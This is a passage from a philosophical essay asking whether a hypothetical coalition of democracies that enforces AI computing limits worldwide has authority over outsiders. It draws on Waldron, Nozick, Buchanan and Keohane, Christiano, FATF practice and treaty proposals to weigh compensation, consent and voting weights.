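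The leaders might say that their authority depends on the true risk, whatever outsiders believe. But then neither side can be sure whether the coalition has any authority. If authority depends instead on what people can reasonably believe, an engineer who has studied the evidence and thinks the risk is tiny does nothing wrong by refusing, and Estlund's argument fails for her.

Supporters of the order would reply that doubt is a reason for caution, and that nobody should point a gun at a crowd even if it is probably unloaded. This seems right, and it is a good reason to stop a laboratory from doing something that many experts think might kill everyone. It is less clear whether caution supports the order as a whole, since a worldwide system of monitoring and sabotage could also go badly wrong.

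People who will never agree about how much risk to accept may still agree to settle the matter by voting. The engineer is part of this disagreement but had no vote, because the coalition counted only votes from inside its own border.

### What outsiders owe to a just institution

John Rawls held that everyone has a natural duty to support and comply with just institutions that "exist and apply to us", whether or not we have agreed to them. Critics asked what makes an institution apply to someone. Powell, writing on libertarianism.org, suggests that if Canada were more just than the United States, people in North Dakota would apparently have to obey Canada. Waldron tries to avoid such results by distinguishing what insiders owe an institution from what outsiders owe it.

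In 1985 French agents blew up the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour and killed an activist. French officials then gave the New Zealand police little help, and many people believe they urged the agents to lie in court. Those officials had never agreed to New Zealand's laws and had probably gained nothing from them. Waldron thinks they still had a duty not to undermine New Zealand's courts, because everyone has a duty not to undermine a just institution anywhere. New Zealanders have a further duty to accept their courts' supervision, including their decisions in disputes about what the rules require.

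On this view, a vote can affect outsiders' duties. If two organisations claimed to administer justice in New Zealand, a Frenchman would need to know which of them he must not subvert. The support of most New Zealanders could settle that question, although he had no part in the choice. Similarly, the members' vote could help give the engineer a duty not to bribe the coalition's inspectors or break into its regulator's computers. But it wouldn't give her a duty to stop at sixteen chips. A driver who keeps to the left in Auckland doesn't undermine French law, and in the same way, running forty chips at home doesn't interfere with how the members govern themselves.

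Her own government can claim protection too. Van der Vossen (2012) argues in *The Asymmetry of Legitimacy* that a legitimate state's protection against outside interference goes beyond what its right to rule enables it to do at home. If so, the coalition can't override her government just by showing that her government has regulated chips badly. The coalition would have a better argument if the bad regulation endangered other countries.

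The leaders could object that the engineer isn't outside their order, because it governs the whole world. Waldron's definitions partly support them, since he counts people as insiders to a rule if its purpose is to deal with their conduct and claims. But if she is an insider, a just institution would have to consider her claims along with everyone else's. Waldron adds that most of us think such an institution must also be democratic, meaning that it settles disagreements about justice by some form of voting among everyone under its jurisdiction. So the engineer owes the order only non-interference if she is outside it, and if she is inside, a vote that left her out counts against its authority over her.

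The popular support would also have to come from across the territory, and if the territory is the whole world, the coalition's own voters are too few to supply it. Waldron would accept hypothetical support, if most people would clearly choose the coalition over a rival and nearly everyone knew this. He would even accept dominance as a reason to support one just and effective organisation over others. A coalition with a large lead in AI might qualify on that ground, but the reason to choose it would then be its power rather than the referendum its leaders cite.

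Another of Waldron's examples is more useful to the coalition. Simmons imagines a group in Montana that sets up a well-run institute to help philosophers and then sends him a request for dues. Simmons thinks he owes nothing, however fair the institute is. Waldron agrees, but only because justice doesn't require people to fund philosophers. If the institute dealt effectively with homelessness, justice required this, and no other organisation was competing to do it, Waldron thinks we might have a duty to pay, even though nobody in the example voted for the institute. By the same reasoning, if the coalition were the only body able to prevent a catastrophe, the engineer might have to obey it even though its founders had appointed themselves.

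The condition that there be no rival authority is hard to meet, because the engineer's government already decides what computers she may run, and she obeys it. To claim her obedience, the coalition would at least have to show that her government's rules don't deal with the danger.

*Waldron's Defence of the Natural Duty of Justice Revisited* (2007) argues that Waldron's distinction between insiders and outsiders fails unless he adds a theory of fairness, on which people who benefit from a scheme should do their share. The notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* suggest that his argument is circular, because states write rules for a limited group and then claim authority because they administer those rules. The coalition would do the same on a larger scale if it wrote a limit for the whole world and then cited that limit to justify governing the engineer.

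The patient complains that the coalition has left her out of its scheme for sharing chips. Waldron imagines a father who divides a cake among his five children while the boy next door asks for a slice. The father may keep the cake for his own children if the boy has already had some from his own family. The coalition could defend its ban on sales in this way if hospitals could buy AI chips elsewhere, but there are hardly any for sale outside the coalition. Waldron thinks that people whom a scheme neglects may sometimes justly demand to be included, and that they may do no wrong by interfering with it to bring about a wider one. This wouldn't excuse a smuggler who got the hospital two chips, because that would help the patient without making a wider scheme any more likely.

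### Nozick's independents

Robert Nozick, who invented the case of the rejected suitors, also worked out in detail how an organisation may treat people who never joined it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines a region with no state, where people pay private agencies to protect their rights and one agency becomes dominant. A few "independents" have not joined and still enforce their own rights, sometimes against the agency's clients.

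An independent who thinks that a client has robbed him may punish the wrong person, or punish the right one too harshly. The agency could keep independents off its clients' land, but some independents might be able to strike from a distance. It could also wait and punish them for their mistakes, but by then a client might be dead. Nozick concludes that the agency may forbid independents to use a procedure against its clients if it considers the procedure unreliable or knows too little about it. Jared Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, explains that the clients have a right not to undergo unreliable procedures and transfer this right to the agency. This is delegation again, but Nozick thinks the clients do have the right they are delegating.

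The coalition's case against the engineer is similar. Her cluster may be harmless, but the coalition can't tell, and if it waited to find out, it might act too late.

Nozick's principle of compensation adds the condition that people who prohibit a risky activity must compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. In one of his examples, people forbid an epileptic to drive because they want to be safe from him. They should make up for what he loses, perhaps by paying for taxis, because he might have driven all his life without hurting anyone. They would presumably owe nothing to a man they stopped from firing a half-loaded revolver at strangers. Nozick's agency compensates independents by protecting them against its own clients, at a reduced price if necessary.

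The engineer is much more like the driver than like the man with the revolver. Suppose renting the computing power she has lost costs $600,000 a year, and running her own chips would have cost $200,000. The coalition would then owe her $400,000 a year. Or it could give her supervised use of its own computers. Nozick would require her to take reasonable steps to limit her losses, rather than do nothing and claim for all of them.

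The compensation she is owed depends on what we compare her situation with. Nozick says that full compensation leaves a person no worse off than she would have been if others had not acted as they did. If the coalition had left her cluster alone, she would have been better off. If there had been no order at all, she might have died in a catastrophe, and the coalition could claim that it had done her a favour and owed her nothing. The first comparison seems fairer, because the order would have protected her just as well if the coalition had made an exception for one harmless cluster.

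The patient gets nothing under this principle, because the coalition hasn't forbidden her to do anything. Nozick saw a related problem when someone buys all the land around another person and traps him without touching him, and he responded by limiting what people may own. Under those limits, the owner of the only waterhole in a desert can't charge whatever he likes, but a researcher who invents a drug may refuse to sell it, since nobody is worse off than if he had never made it. The coalition's chips are more like the drug than the waterhole, unless it also stops other countries from making their own. So the engineer would receive $400,000 a year, while the patient, who might die, would have no claim. Anyone who finds this unacceptable will need another principle, such as a duty to help the sick.

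Libertarian anarchists attacked Nozick from the other side. The economist Murray Rothbard, whom Warren quotes, thought that if people may forcibly stop an activity because it is risky, there is virtually no limit to what they may stop. By that reasoning, a coalition that treats forty chips as too risky today could decide next year that four are too many.

Having to pay compensation would restrain the coalition a little. Suppose that lowering the limit from thirty-two chips to sixteen would close another 20,000 harmless clusters, whose owners would lose $50,000 a year on average. Compensating them would cost $1 billion a year, or a dollar for each citizen of the coalition. The voters might think this cheap, but they would at least see a cost that outsiders would otherwise bear alone.

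Warren finds the principle of compensation highly dubious. Nozick seems to think that an offer of compensation prevents a violation of rights even if the independent refuses it. The engineer might well refuse, because she wants to forecast floods on her own machines and never offered to sell that freedom.

Even if Nozick's argument succeeds, it shows only that the coalition may stop the engineer if it compensates her. The coalition's choice of sixteen chips still doesn't give her a duty to run that number.

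The referendum is also a poor substitute for the consent of Nozick's clients, who each chose to join. A majority can't transfer the rights of the 400 million citizens who voted against the order. Simmons notes that, for Nozick, people hold a right to punish collectively, and an agency has special standing because it holds the largest share of that right. Each willing client adds to its share. The coalition can count only its 600 million supporters, so a rival group with a billion willing members would have a better claim.

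### If the referendum had failed

To see what the vote contributes, suppose the referendum fails by 60% to 40% but everything else stays the same, and the members' governments run the same order anyway because they fear a catastrophe. Those governments wrong their own citizens, who refused to authorise it. But the engineer's forty chips are as dangerous as before, and the coalition is as good or bad a judge of them. If it would have been wrong for her to refuse the coalition's direction in an emergency, it is still wrong. Kant's objection is also unchanged, since the coalition's will did not include hers in either case.

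Suppose that the vote was unanimous but advanced AI turned out to pose no special danger. Raz's thesis would give the coalition no authority, because people would not avoid any harm by obeying it. Estlund's argument would also fail, because refusing the coalition's direction would not be wrong. Waldron's reason for obeying a self-appointed institute would no longer apply, because there would be no problem for the institute to solve. The vote would not replace any of these grounds, however many people took part.

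The vote matters most on Waldron's theory. If the members' own people had rejected the order, the engineer would have less reason to regard it as the institution she must not undermine. But that duty is a duty not to interfere with how the members govern themselves, and she can fulfil it with all forty chips running.

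## Does it matter that the members are democracies, or that many outsiders live under autocracies?

Most people would rather have a security order run by democracies than one run by dictatorships, and they have good reasons. These are reasons to trust the coalition, but they don't by themselves create a duty to obey it.

### Why democratic members might be safer

When a democratic government misuses force abroad, newspapers can expose it, courts can rule against it and voters can remove it. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* (2011), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane examine this argument in detail as it applies to military intervention. They consider a coalition of liberal constitutional democracies, meaning states with secure civil rights, independent courts and a strong civil society as well as elections. The argument for such a coalition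 is that its members are more committed to human rights than other states, and that a free press and political opposition help them make better decisions.

These checks could help outsiders who have no vote. Suppose the coalition wrongly disables a hundred computing sites and conceals the mistakes. In a democracy, an official could leak the list, a newspaper could print it and the opposition could demand an inquiry. The resident who lost her electricity might then get an apology and some money, even though none of these people are accountable to her.

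But the checks don't make democracies reluctant to use force. The Stanley Center's *Bridging the Foreign Policy Divide* counts nine major American military interventions between 1989 and 2003, or about one every eighteen months. Some may have been right, so the number alone proves little. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is more troubling. The Bush administration publicly justified it mainly by claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but none were found. The United States had a free press, independent courts and an elected Congress, which had voted to authorise the war. American voters re-elected President Bush the following year, perhaps for other reasons, and Iraqis could not vote in that election.

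### A case beforehand and a review afterwards

Buchanan and Keohane had already proposed stronger checks in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004). By preventive force they mean military action against a harm that is neither happening nor imminent. Using force to close the engineer's cluster would be preventive, since her chips were not about to produce anything dangerous. Buchanan and Keohane think preventive force can be justified, but only under rules that hold both its supporters and its opponents accountable for what they say and do.

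Under their scheme, a state that wanted to act would first enter into a contract with a diverse group of states. It would then present its evidence to the United Nations Security Council and agree to let an impartial body judge afterwards whether its claims had been accurate and its action proportionate. If the findings were bad, the state would face sanctions. States that had opposed the action could also face sanctions if the review went against them.

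Powerful states might promise compensation and then refuse to pay, so Buchanan and Keohane suggest that these states put assets in escrow in advance, as the United States and Iran did when they settled the hostage crisis in 1981. A permanent member of the Security Council might veto a report that criticised it. To prevent this, the Council could agree beforehand to treat votes on the report as procedural, because procedural votes can't be vetoed.

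Even in 2004, Buchanan and Keohane did not think democratic membership was enough. The state could take its case to a coalition of democracies only after the Security Council had blocked the action. The coalition would have its own procedures for justifying the action beforehand and reviewing it afterward, and it would have to accept that review.

An AI security order could copy some of this. The coalition could put $10 billion in escrow before it disabled anything, so that the resident could claim compensation without suing a foreign government. Justifying each action beforehand would be harder, because governments usually have weeks or months to argue about a war, while the coalition's systems might flag and disable a hundred sites overnight. The coalition could instead defend its general rules in advance, including the sixteen-chip limit, and let reviewers examine every shutdown afterwards.

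Those reviewers would sometimes struggle to say who had been right. Inspectors in Iraq could look for weapons, but inspectors at a disabled laboratory could find out what it had been training and might still disagree about whether the finished system would have hurt anyone. That would make it difficult to penalise a government for opposing the shutdown, or the coalition for ordering it.

### Whose losses do the voters notice?

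By 2011, Buchanan and Keohane had become sceptical of the democratic coalition they had earlier proposed as a fallback. They point out that democratic institutions make leaders accountable to their own citizens and not to foreigners. Leaders may therefore give too little weight to the harm an intervention does to the people it is supposed to help. They may also pursue their countries' own interests while sincerely believing their reasons are humanitarian.

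Suppose human reviewers could reduce the coalition's wrongful shutdowns from a hundred a year to twenty for $2 billion, or two dollars per coalition citizen. Taxpayers in every member country would pay, but nearly all the benefit would go to people abroad. People in the resident's city could not vote against a politician who promised to abolish the reviews. Voters in member countries will check the coalition more reliably when they share the outsiders' interests, for instance in preventing a catastrophe or exposing corrupt inspectors.

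Álvarez raises a similar problem about democracies' duties to the rest of the world in *Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation*. Thomas Christiano accepts much of this criticism in *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake* (2016). He agrees that democracies' bias towards their own members helps to explain why rich countries miss their foreign aid targets and subsidise their farmers at the expense of poorer ones. But he doubts that the bias is inherent in democracy. Protesters against the Vietnam War were partly concerned about the Vietnamese, and a few countries give well over the international aid target of 0.7% of national income.

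Christiano seems right that voters can care about foreigners. But the resident would still depend on their goodwill, whereas an outside review with money in escrow would help her even when voters weren't thinking about her.

Buchanan and Keohane designed their reviews to deal with this bias, but they saw that reviews would not stop many states from regarding a democratic coalition as a hostile alliance. One of the two attended meetings in Shanghai and Beijing about a "concert of democracies", which a group of American scholars had proposed in 2006, and the Chinese participants criticised the idea vehemently. A draft treaty for the concert obliged its members not to use force against one another, so the countries that authorised interventions would have been exempt from them. A security order would deserve the same complaint if it disabled foreign clusters but left members' own laboratories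 alone.

Chinese hostility doesn't prove that a coalition lacks authority, since people can be wrong about who has a right to rule. But hostility does make the coalition less effective. Other states might refuse to cooperate with it, form alliances against it, or stop working with its members on unrelated problems such as climate change. Buchanan and Keohane concluded that somewhat better decisions were not worth these risks.

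The members might also become less democratic. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg measures democracy with the help of thousands of country experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy, a status the country had held for more than fifty years. The report's measure of Congress's power to restrain the president fell by a third in 2025, while its measures of American elections stayed stable.

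This matters because a coalition's mandate comes from elections, but outsiders get most of their protection from legislatures, courts and journalists. American voters could give the coalition just as good a mandate while those other checks weakened. If the coalition admitted only the countries that V-Dem calls liberal democracies, it would exclude the United States, where several of the leading AI companies are based.

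### Inviting intervention in advance

Buchanan and Keohane now prefer an arrangement in which a country authorises intervention against itself in advance. For example, an elected government that feared a coup would sign a contract with a group of democratic states. If soldiers overthrew the government, or violence broke out that it couldn't control, those states could intervene without waiting for the Security Council.

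They see this as a contract with the country's people, with the government acting as their agent. A legitimate government could therefore cancel it at any time, but soldiers who had just seized power could not. Only violence or the threat of it could trigger an intervention. A claim that the elected government was slowly becoming authoritarian would not be enough, because outsiders would find it too hard to judge. Nine of the Security Council's fifteen members could vote to invalidate the contract, and no permanent member could veto that decision.

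A democracy outside the coalition could adapt the idea to AI. Its parliament might agree that the coalition could disable a data centre on its territory if the site exceeded a set limit and the national police had failed to shut it down within two days. The parliament would choose the limit and which foreign states could act. If the engineer lived there, she could vote for a party that opposed the contract. The coalition would then have permission from the people in whose country it acted, which a referendum among its own citizens could not provide.

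Such contracts would work best with countries already willing to cooperate. A government that hoped to profit from a dangerous project wouldn't sign one, or might sign and then cancel just before the project was finished. The coalition could ask for a long notice period, but it couldn't impose one on a country that had never signed.

However, the coalition could pressure countries to sign. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that other states could sometimes make signing a condition of joining a valuable trade regime. If the coalition did this with AI chips, the patient's government might agree to let foreign agents disable its data centres because a hospital needed two chips. That would be consent of a sort, but it would be hard to call it her country's free choice.

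### When two democratic mandates conflict

Suppose the engineer lives in a democracy that holds its own referendum and rejects the security order by 70% to 30%. Its parliament then passes a law allowing anyone to run up to sixty-four chips, with regular inspections by a national agency. The coalition has a mandate to close her cluster, but her government has a mandate to leave it open, and she took part only in her own country's vote.

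If the coalition claims that its mandate counts for more because more people voted for it, it would also have to accept a vote across all the world's democracies, which could go against it. According to Nord and colleagues, 2.2 billion people live in democracies. If all of the coalition's 1.0 billion citizens are among them, another 1.2 billion live in democracies that stayed out. Suppose that 60% of those people would vote against the order, giving 720 million against and 480 million in favour. With the coalition's own votes added, the order loses by 1,120 million to 1,080 million.

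It isn't clear that the number of people on each side should decide the matter anyway. Christiano (2015), in *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime*, imagines that China and Vietnam settle the terms of a treaty by a majority vote of everyone in the two countries. Each vote would count equally, but because China has far more people, Vietnam could end up with laws that didn't fit its institutions. He thinks both states should have to agree to the terms instead. Similarly, the engineer's country doesn't lose its right to govern itself just because a billion people elsewhere would prefer a different rule.

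Being more democratic doesn't seem to give a government authority over outsiders either. Denmark gets one of the highest scores in V-Dem's ratings, but nobody thinks its parliament may therefore set speed limits in Texas.

The vote in the engineer's country included the people who would have to live with the rule there. That advantage seems decisive for anything whose effects stay inside the country, and probably for a flood-forecasting cluster. It is much less convincing for a laboratory that could kill people elsewhere. Her fellow citizens can't authorise the laboratory to endanger the rest of the world, just as the Americans in Arrhenius's example couldn't authorise fallout over Mexico.

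Christiano judges such a conflict more usefully, by asking why the country refused. He thinks international rules get their authority mainly from fair agreements between representative states, because states are still the best means we have of holding power accountable to people. But he also thinks states must cooperate on a few morally mandatory aims, such as preserving peace, preventing the worst human rights abuses and avoiding environmental catastrophe. Since people reasonably disagree about how to achieve these aims, a state may refuse a particular agreement if it explains its reasons in good faith and proposes a workable alternative.

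A state loses this protection if it refuses for a bad reason. It may be ignoring overwhelming scientific evidence, benefiting from other countries' efforts without contributing, or insisting on an alternative that would defeat the aim. Other states may then press it to cooperate, and in some cases coerce it, as long as they act proportionately.

Preventing an AI catastrophe plausibly counts as part of preserving peace and security, although Christiano doesn't discuss it. The engineer's country has offered an alternative, with inspections and a limit of its own, so its refusal looks reasonable. A country that attracted reckless laboratories by promising not to inspect them would have a much weaker defence. It would be harder to accuse a country of ignoring the science on AI than in Christiano's example of a state that rejects what 97% of well-informed climate scientists believe, because AI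 experts are nowhere near such agreement about the risk.

The coalition's best argument would be that limits don't work if they differ between states. Christiano compares a state that insists on its own standard to a group of drivers who adopt their own rules of the road. The new rules might be better if everyone followed them, but are disastrous if only some do. If a dangerous project could move to wherever the limit was sixty-four chips, a limit of sixteen elsewhere would achieve little. The coalition would have to show that such moves were likely and that national inspections couldn't prevent them.

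Christiano also leaves it to the community of states to judge whether a refusal is reasonable. The coalition is only part of that community, and it is a party to the dispute. If the community did decide against the engineer's country, the country would lose its protection because it had refused for a bad reason, not because of the coalition's referendum.

Christiano's requirement that agreements be fair poses a problem for Amodei's plan to leave countries worse off if they stay outside. Christiano thinks a fair negotiation must be free of force, fraud and the pressure that comes from very unequal economic or military power. The international lawyer Besson similarly says that a democratic state's consent must be free, fair and informed. Christiano admits that we can't fully achieve fair negotiation while some countries are so much richer than others, and suggests that poor countries bargain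 together, as workers do in a trade union. A dozen countries that wanted medical chips might get better terms from the coalition than the patient's government could get alone.

### People whose governments do not speak for them

All of this assumes that outsiders have governments that represent them, and most don't. Nord and colleagues report that 74% of the world's population, or 6 billion people, lived in autocracies at the end of 2025. If the coalition's citizens all live in democracies, about five in six outsiders live under autocracies.

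In Christiano's account, people have a say through their state. They choose a government to negotiate for them and can remove it if they dislike the result. This is why he says that the consenting states must be highly representative. The dissident has no say in whether her government signs an agreement with the coalition or refuses it. Fairer negotiations might even harm her, because they would give more influence to the ruler who reads her messages.

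Buchanan and Keohane's contracts don't cover the dissident either. Only a democratic government could sign one, because Buchanan and Keohane don't want foreign troops to help dictators stay in office. That restriction is sensible, but it means the dissident's people can't invite help in advance through their current government.

David Lefkowitz, in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (2016), argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve, even if they are neither democratic nor the product of a fair agreement. This could apply to people under autocracies. Christiano accepts the possibility but thinks such authority is weaker and less secure, since people disagree so much about what an institution will achieve. This kind of legitimacy also wouldn't depend on the coalition's members being democracies, except insofar as democracies achieve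 better results.

Some autocracies represent their people better than others. According to Re: Russia, V-Dem's figures put 3.8 billion people in electoral autocracies and 2.3 billion in closed ones. V-Dem counts India as an autocracy, but Indians have contested elections and often vote out their state governments. An Indian who is unhappy with the coalition's limit therefore has some way to make her government listen, while a North Korean has almost none.

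### May the coalition speak for them instead?

The coalition's leaders might reason that the coalition may speak for the dissident because she has no government that does, somebody ought to look after her interests, and the coalition's members know how to represent people from doing it at home.

Suppose a woman discovers that her lawyer is taking bribes from the other side, which leaves her with nobody to speak for her in court. A lawyer from another case may be honest and skilled, and he may tell the judge what he has seen, but he can't accept a settlement in her name because she never hired him and can't dismiss him. Similarly, the coalition can try to protect the dissident and tell the world how her government treats her, but it can't agree to the sixteen-chip limit on her behalf.

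The argument would also let too many governments speak for the dissident. The democracies that rejected the order represent their own citizens as well as the members do. If being a democracy entitled a government to speak for people under autocracies, the coalition could say that the dissident supported the order while the engineer's government said that she opposed it.

The coalition would also have to decide whose government had failed badly enough. If it relied on V-Dem's ratings, it could claim to speak for more than a billion Indians. Most of them, including many who voted against their prime minister, would presumably find this outrageous.

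Living under an autocracy makes some difference to what the coalition may do. When the coalition overrides the engineer's parliament, it overrides a decision that she and her neighbours helped to make. A dictator has less to complain about when he is overridden, because his people had no such part in his decision. If his laboratory is about to release something deadly, he can't object that they voted for it. But this weakens only the dictator's complaint. If the engineer lived in his country, she would still own forty harmless chips, and she would have even fewer people to help her get them back.

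### Can the coalition answer by letting everyone join?

Jordan Ryan of the Toda Peace Institute made a related criticism of Amodei's coalition in June 2026. He argues that a coalition that claims authority from its democratic legitimacy "weakens that claim when it builds governance to exclude". If democracies deserve to make rules because they let people help make them, they undermine that argument when they write rules for people who can't take part. Ryan notes that developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of benefits, although many are especially exposed to biological and cyber attacks.

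Amodei's essay contains a possible reply. The coalition would start with democracies that already share its values, then admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet its standards, until ideally the whole world belonged. On this view, the coalition excludes countries only until they qualify, and its claim to legitimacy should strengthen as it grows.

Open membership is a partial answer, because a country that could join tomorrow on fair terms has less to complain about than one that could never join. But the coalition would be enforcing its order on countries that hadn't yet joined, and the founders would have written the standards without them. New members would need the power to reopen the sixteen-chip limit, and even then a country might reasonably prefer to stay out.

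Amodei also has a good reason for not admitting everyone at once. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. Without this condition, the coalition could admit the dissident's government immediately and would look much more inclusive, but her ruler would then have a vote on the order and a supply of chips. Ryan's criticism is strongest for countries like the engineer's, whose governments could represent their people's views in the coalition. It is weaker for the dissident, who would gain nothing from a seat her ruler occupied.

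If the dissident's government had to stop reading her messages to join the coalition, the offer of membership might help her more than a vote on chip limits would. But her ruler would decide whether to accept the offer, and Amodei expects that some regimes will refuse. He proposes that the democracies "contain and outcompete" those regimes, so the dissident would stay outside the coalition for as long as her ruler refused to join.

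## How could outsiders be given a say, and what do existing bodies show?

Open membership would take years to reach most outsiders, and it would never reach the dissident if her ruler kept her country out. In the meantime, a coalition could give outsiders a say in other ways. Other bodies already make rules for people who don't belong to them. We can compare them by asking who decides, who has to live with the decision, and what say those people have. In the invented coalition, one billion people decide, 8.2 billion live with the result, and the 7.2 billion outside have no say.

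### States that did not sign

The default rule in international law favours the engineer's country. Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty "does not create either obligations or rights for a third State without its consent". Article 35 adds that an outside state takes on a duty only by accepting it expressly in writing. If thirty democracies sign a treaty that limits clusters to sixteen chips, a country that stays out takes on no new legal duties.

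This protects outsiders less than it seems to. The thirty states can promise one another not to export chips. That promise covers only their own conduct, so the patient's hospital can lose its supply without taking on any duty. The limit could also become customary law if states in general came to follow it and regard it as legally binding. Customary law binds even states that signed nothing, unless they objected persistently from the start. But thirty states can't create custom for the whole world just by announcing it.

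Article 2(6) of the United Nations Charter requires the organisation to ensure that non-members act on the Charter's principles "so far as may be necessary for the maintenance of international peace and security". In 1945 the UN had 51 members, and Germany, Japan and Switzerland were outside it. Lawyers have disagreed about whether the article placed duties on such states or only governed how the UN dealt with them. The Swiss government acted as if it had no duty. When the Security Council ordered sanctions against Iraq in 1990, Switzerland imposed them too, but called this an autonomous decision. It joined the UN in 2002, after a referendum.

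A coalition could cite Article 2(6) of the UN Charter to show that states have long claimed to keep the peace among non-members. But the UN dealt with its outsiders mainly by admitting them. It now has 193 members, so the article applies to hardly any states.

The closest thing to a worldwide rule on dangerous technology is Security Council Resolution 1540, from April 2004. It requires every state to have laws that ban terrorists and other private groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to control the materials they would need. Fifteen states voted on it, but it bound all 191 UN members at the time to change their laws if necessary. The other members could speak at an open meeting before the vote, and some, including India, objected to the Council acting as a legislature.

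Resolution 1540 is a strong precedent for supporters of a security order, since fifteen governments made a rule for everyone because the danger was global. But India had accepted the Council's power in advance by signing the Charter, which obliges members to carry out the Council's decisions, even if India disliked this one. The engineer's country has signed nothing that gives the coalition any power. Resolution 1540 also leaves each state to write and enforce its own laws, so her parliament would have had some choice about how to comply.

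### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is more like the coalition Amodei describes, because it influences outsiders without a treaty. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about forty members, including two regional organisations and Russia, which it suspended in 2023. China and Saudi Arabia are also members, so FATF is not a group of democracies. Its work reaches a network of more than 200 jurisdictions, according to The Tribune's *Barbados, Namibia, Thailand join FATF guest initiative* (2026). Roughly a fifth of those jurisdictions therefore set the standards by which FATF and its regional partners judge the rest.

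FATF's main tool is a pair of public lists. According to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026), the grey list names countries that have serious weaknesses but have promised to fix them by a deadline. For countries on the black list, which in October 2026 were Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, FATF calls for banks to take extra care and, in the worst cases, for countermeasures. FATF itself imposes no legal duties on banks, so an American bank's duties come from American law.

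FATF does not ask banks to apply extra checks to grey-listed countries, and it discourages them from cutting off whole classes of customers, but some banks do more than it asks. Côte d'Ivoire, which is not a member, spent two years on the list before FATF removed it in October 2026. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) notes that a listing can lead foreign banks to examine transactions more closely, causing delay and expense. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimates that a listing reduced the money flowing into a country by 7.6% of its national income on average.

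To get off the list, Côte d'Ivoire tightened its supervision of banks, made it easier to find out who owned companies, and prosecuted more money launderers. This doesn't show that FATF had authority over the country, even though its government had agreed to the plan and the reforms may well have been good for Ivorians. A government that needs foreign banks has a strong reason to comply whether or not it has a duty to. If the coalition controlled nearly all the world's AI chips, outsiders would probably comply with it too, and that wouldn't show that the coalition had authority over them either.

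FATF listens to non-members mostly through regional bodies, such as the one for West Africa. It also invites a few as guests. Barbados, Namibia and Thailand can attend its main meeting and working groups for a year from October 2026. FATF's president says that earlier guests helped it understand the risks in a wider range of countries. But at three guests a year, it would take about half a century for each of the 160 or so jurisdictions outside FATF to have one turn.

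If the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) had listened more to outsiders, it might have discovered one problem earlier. In October 2026 its president said that 84% of the outcomes it had assessed in the least developed countries showed low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Very poor states struggle to meet most standards, so the figure doesn't prove that FATF's were badly designed. Still, countries with large financial systems wrote them. FATF has now agreed to introduce tailored assessments for countries with little capacity, The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports, but it is keeping the standards.

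A coalition could repeat this mistake. Suppose it let outsiders have more than sixteen chips if they installed tamper-proof cameras and reported daily to an inspector. A hospital in Canada could manage that more easily than one in Chad, even if neither had anything to hide. But FATF rightly applies its rules to its own members, which a democratic coalition might not do. It put two members on its grey list, Türkiye in 2021 and South Africa in 2023.

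### Votes in proportion to stakes

The most obvious way to give outsiders a say is to let them vote. If everyone had one vote, outsiders would make up 88% of the world's electorate. The coalition would need many months to organise the ballot, and the dissident's own government would probably count her vote.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, argue that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it. This is attractive because it can prevent a majority from choosing an option that leaves the group worse off overall. Suppose that two members would each gain one unit of benefit if the coalition set its limit at sixteen chips instead of sixty-four, and the engineer would lose five. With one vote each, sixteen wins by two to one, although the three lose three units in total. If each has as many votes as units at stake, sixteen loses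 by five to two.

More generally, if votes are weighted by stakes and everyone votes for whichever of two options is better for her, the option with the greater total benefit always wins. This assumes somebody has measured the stakes correctly. It also assumes that the total is what matters, which is doubtful when the decision might violate someone's rights.

If the coalition's referendum weighted votes by stake, each of its 1.0 billion citizens could have one vote. If an average outsider had half as much at stake as a citizen, the 7.2 billion outsiders would hold 3.6 billion of the 4.6 billion votes, or about 78%. The two groups would have equal power only if an average outsider's stake were about 14% of a citizen's (1.0 divided by 7.2).

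Anyone who thinks votes should be proportional to people's stake in a decision will find it very difficult to defend a referendum in which outsiders had no vote. If the security order is mainly about survival, an outsider has as much to lose as a member. If it is mainly about who may use chips, the outsider may have more to lose, because members can still buy them.

The order could still pass with proportional votes. If 60% of the coalition's citizens supported it, as they did in the original referendum, it would need a little over 47% of the outsiders' votes. Many outsiders fear dangerous AI, and some fear their own governments.

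If votes are weighted by stake, whoever measures the stakes can decide the result. Members keep a narrow majority if officials put the average outsider's stake at 13% of a member's, but lose it at 15%. Nobody can measure stakes that precisely, and a vote on the right figure would first require deciding who could take part, as the people in the village hall discovered.

Someone would also have to decide which stakes count. The owner of a reckless laboratory might lose billions if the order passed, and it would be perverse to give him thousands of votes for that reason. These problems seem serious enough to rule out exact weights, but they don't count against the rougher judgement that 7.2 billion people should have some power.

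### Seats on a council

Most international bodies give votes to states instead of people. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, would do the same in its proposed International Superintelligence Agency. Each party to the treaty would have one vote in a conference that met at least once a year. The conference would set overall policy and elect ten members, spread fairly across the world's regions, to two-year terms on a fifteen-seat executive council. The other five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council: Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States.

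These rules are fairly generous to small states that join. The five permanent members would have no veto, and eight of the fifteen votes would settle most questions. Choosing the agency's director would take a two-thirds majority, so the ten elected members could do it even if all five permanent members objected. But one vote per state is a crude way of representing people. An Icelander would have over 3,000 times as much voting power in the conference as an Indian.

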